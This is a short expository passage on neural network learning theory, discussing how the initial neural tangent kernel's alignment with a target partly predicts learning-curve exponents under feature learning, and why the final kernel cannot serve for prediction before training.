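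For networks that learn features, the initial kernel's alignment with the target only partly explains the learning curve. Vyas and colleagues measured a learning-curve exponent of 0.307 for a network and 0.213 for its initial NTK, which would be equal if alignment were the full explanation. Products of a few inputs are a more extreme case, since networks learn them despite their having almost no alignment with the initial kernel.

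Initial alignment still seems to help predict performance with feature learning. In the model of Bordelon and colleagues, the exponent 2r/(1 + r) increases with r, so a network whose initial kernel suits the target better should also do better with feature learning. The circle and MNIST experiments support the formula, but the late stage on CIFAR-5M departs from it. Bordelon and colleagues suggest using this ordering to compare architectures with little compute, but they say the prediction needs more stress testing.

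The alternative is to use the kernel at the end of training, whose predictions match the network's. However, its alignment comes from training on the labels, and a network that fits random labels also changes its kernel. Distinguishing useful alignment from memorised labels requires measuring alignment on new labelled samples, which amounts to measuring the test error. The final kernel therefore describes what the network has learned, but it cannot be used to make predictions before training.
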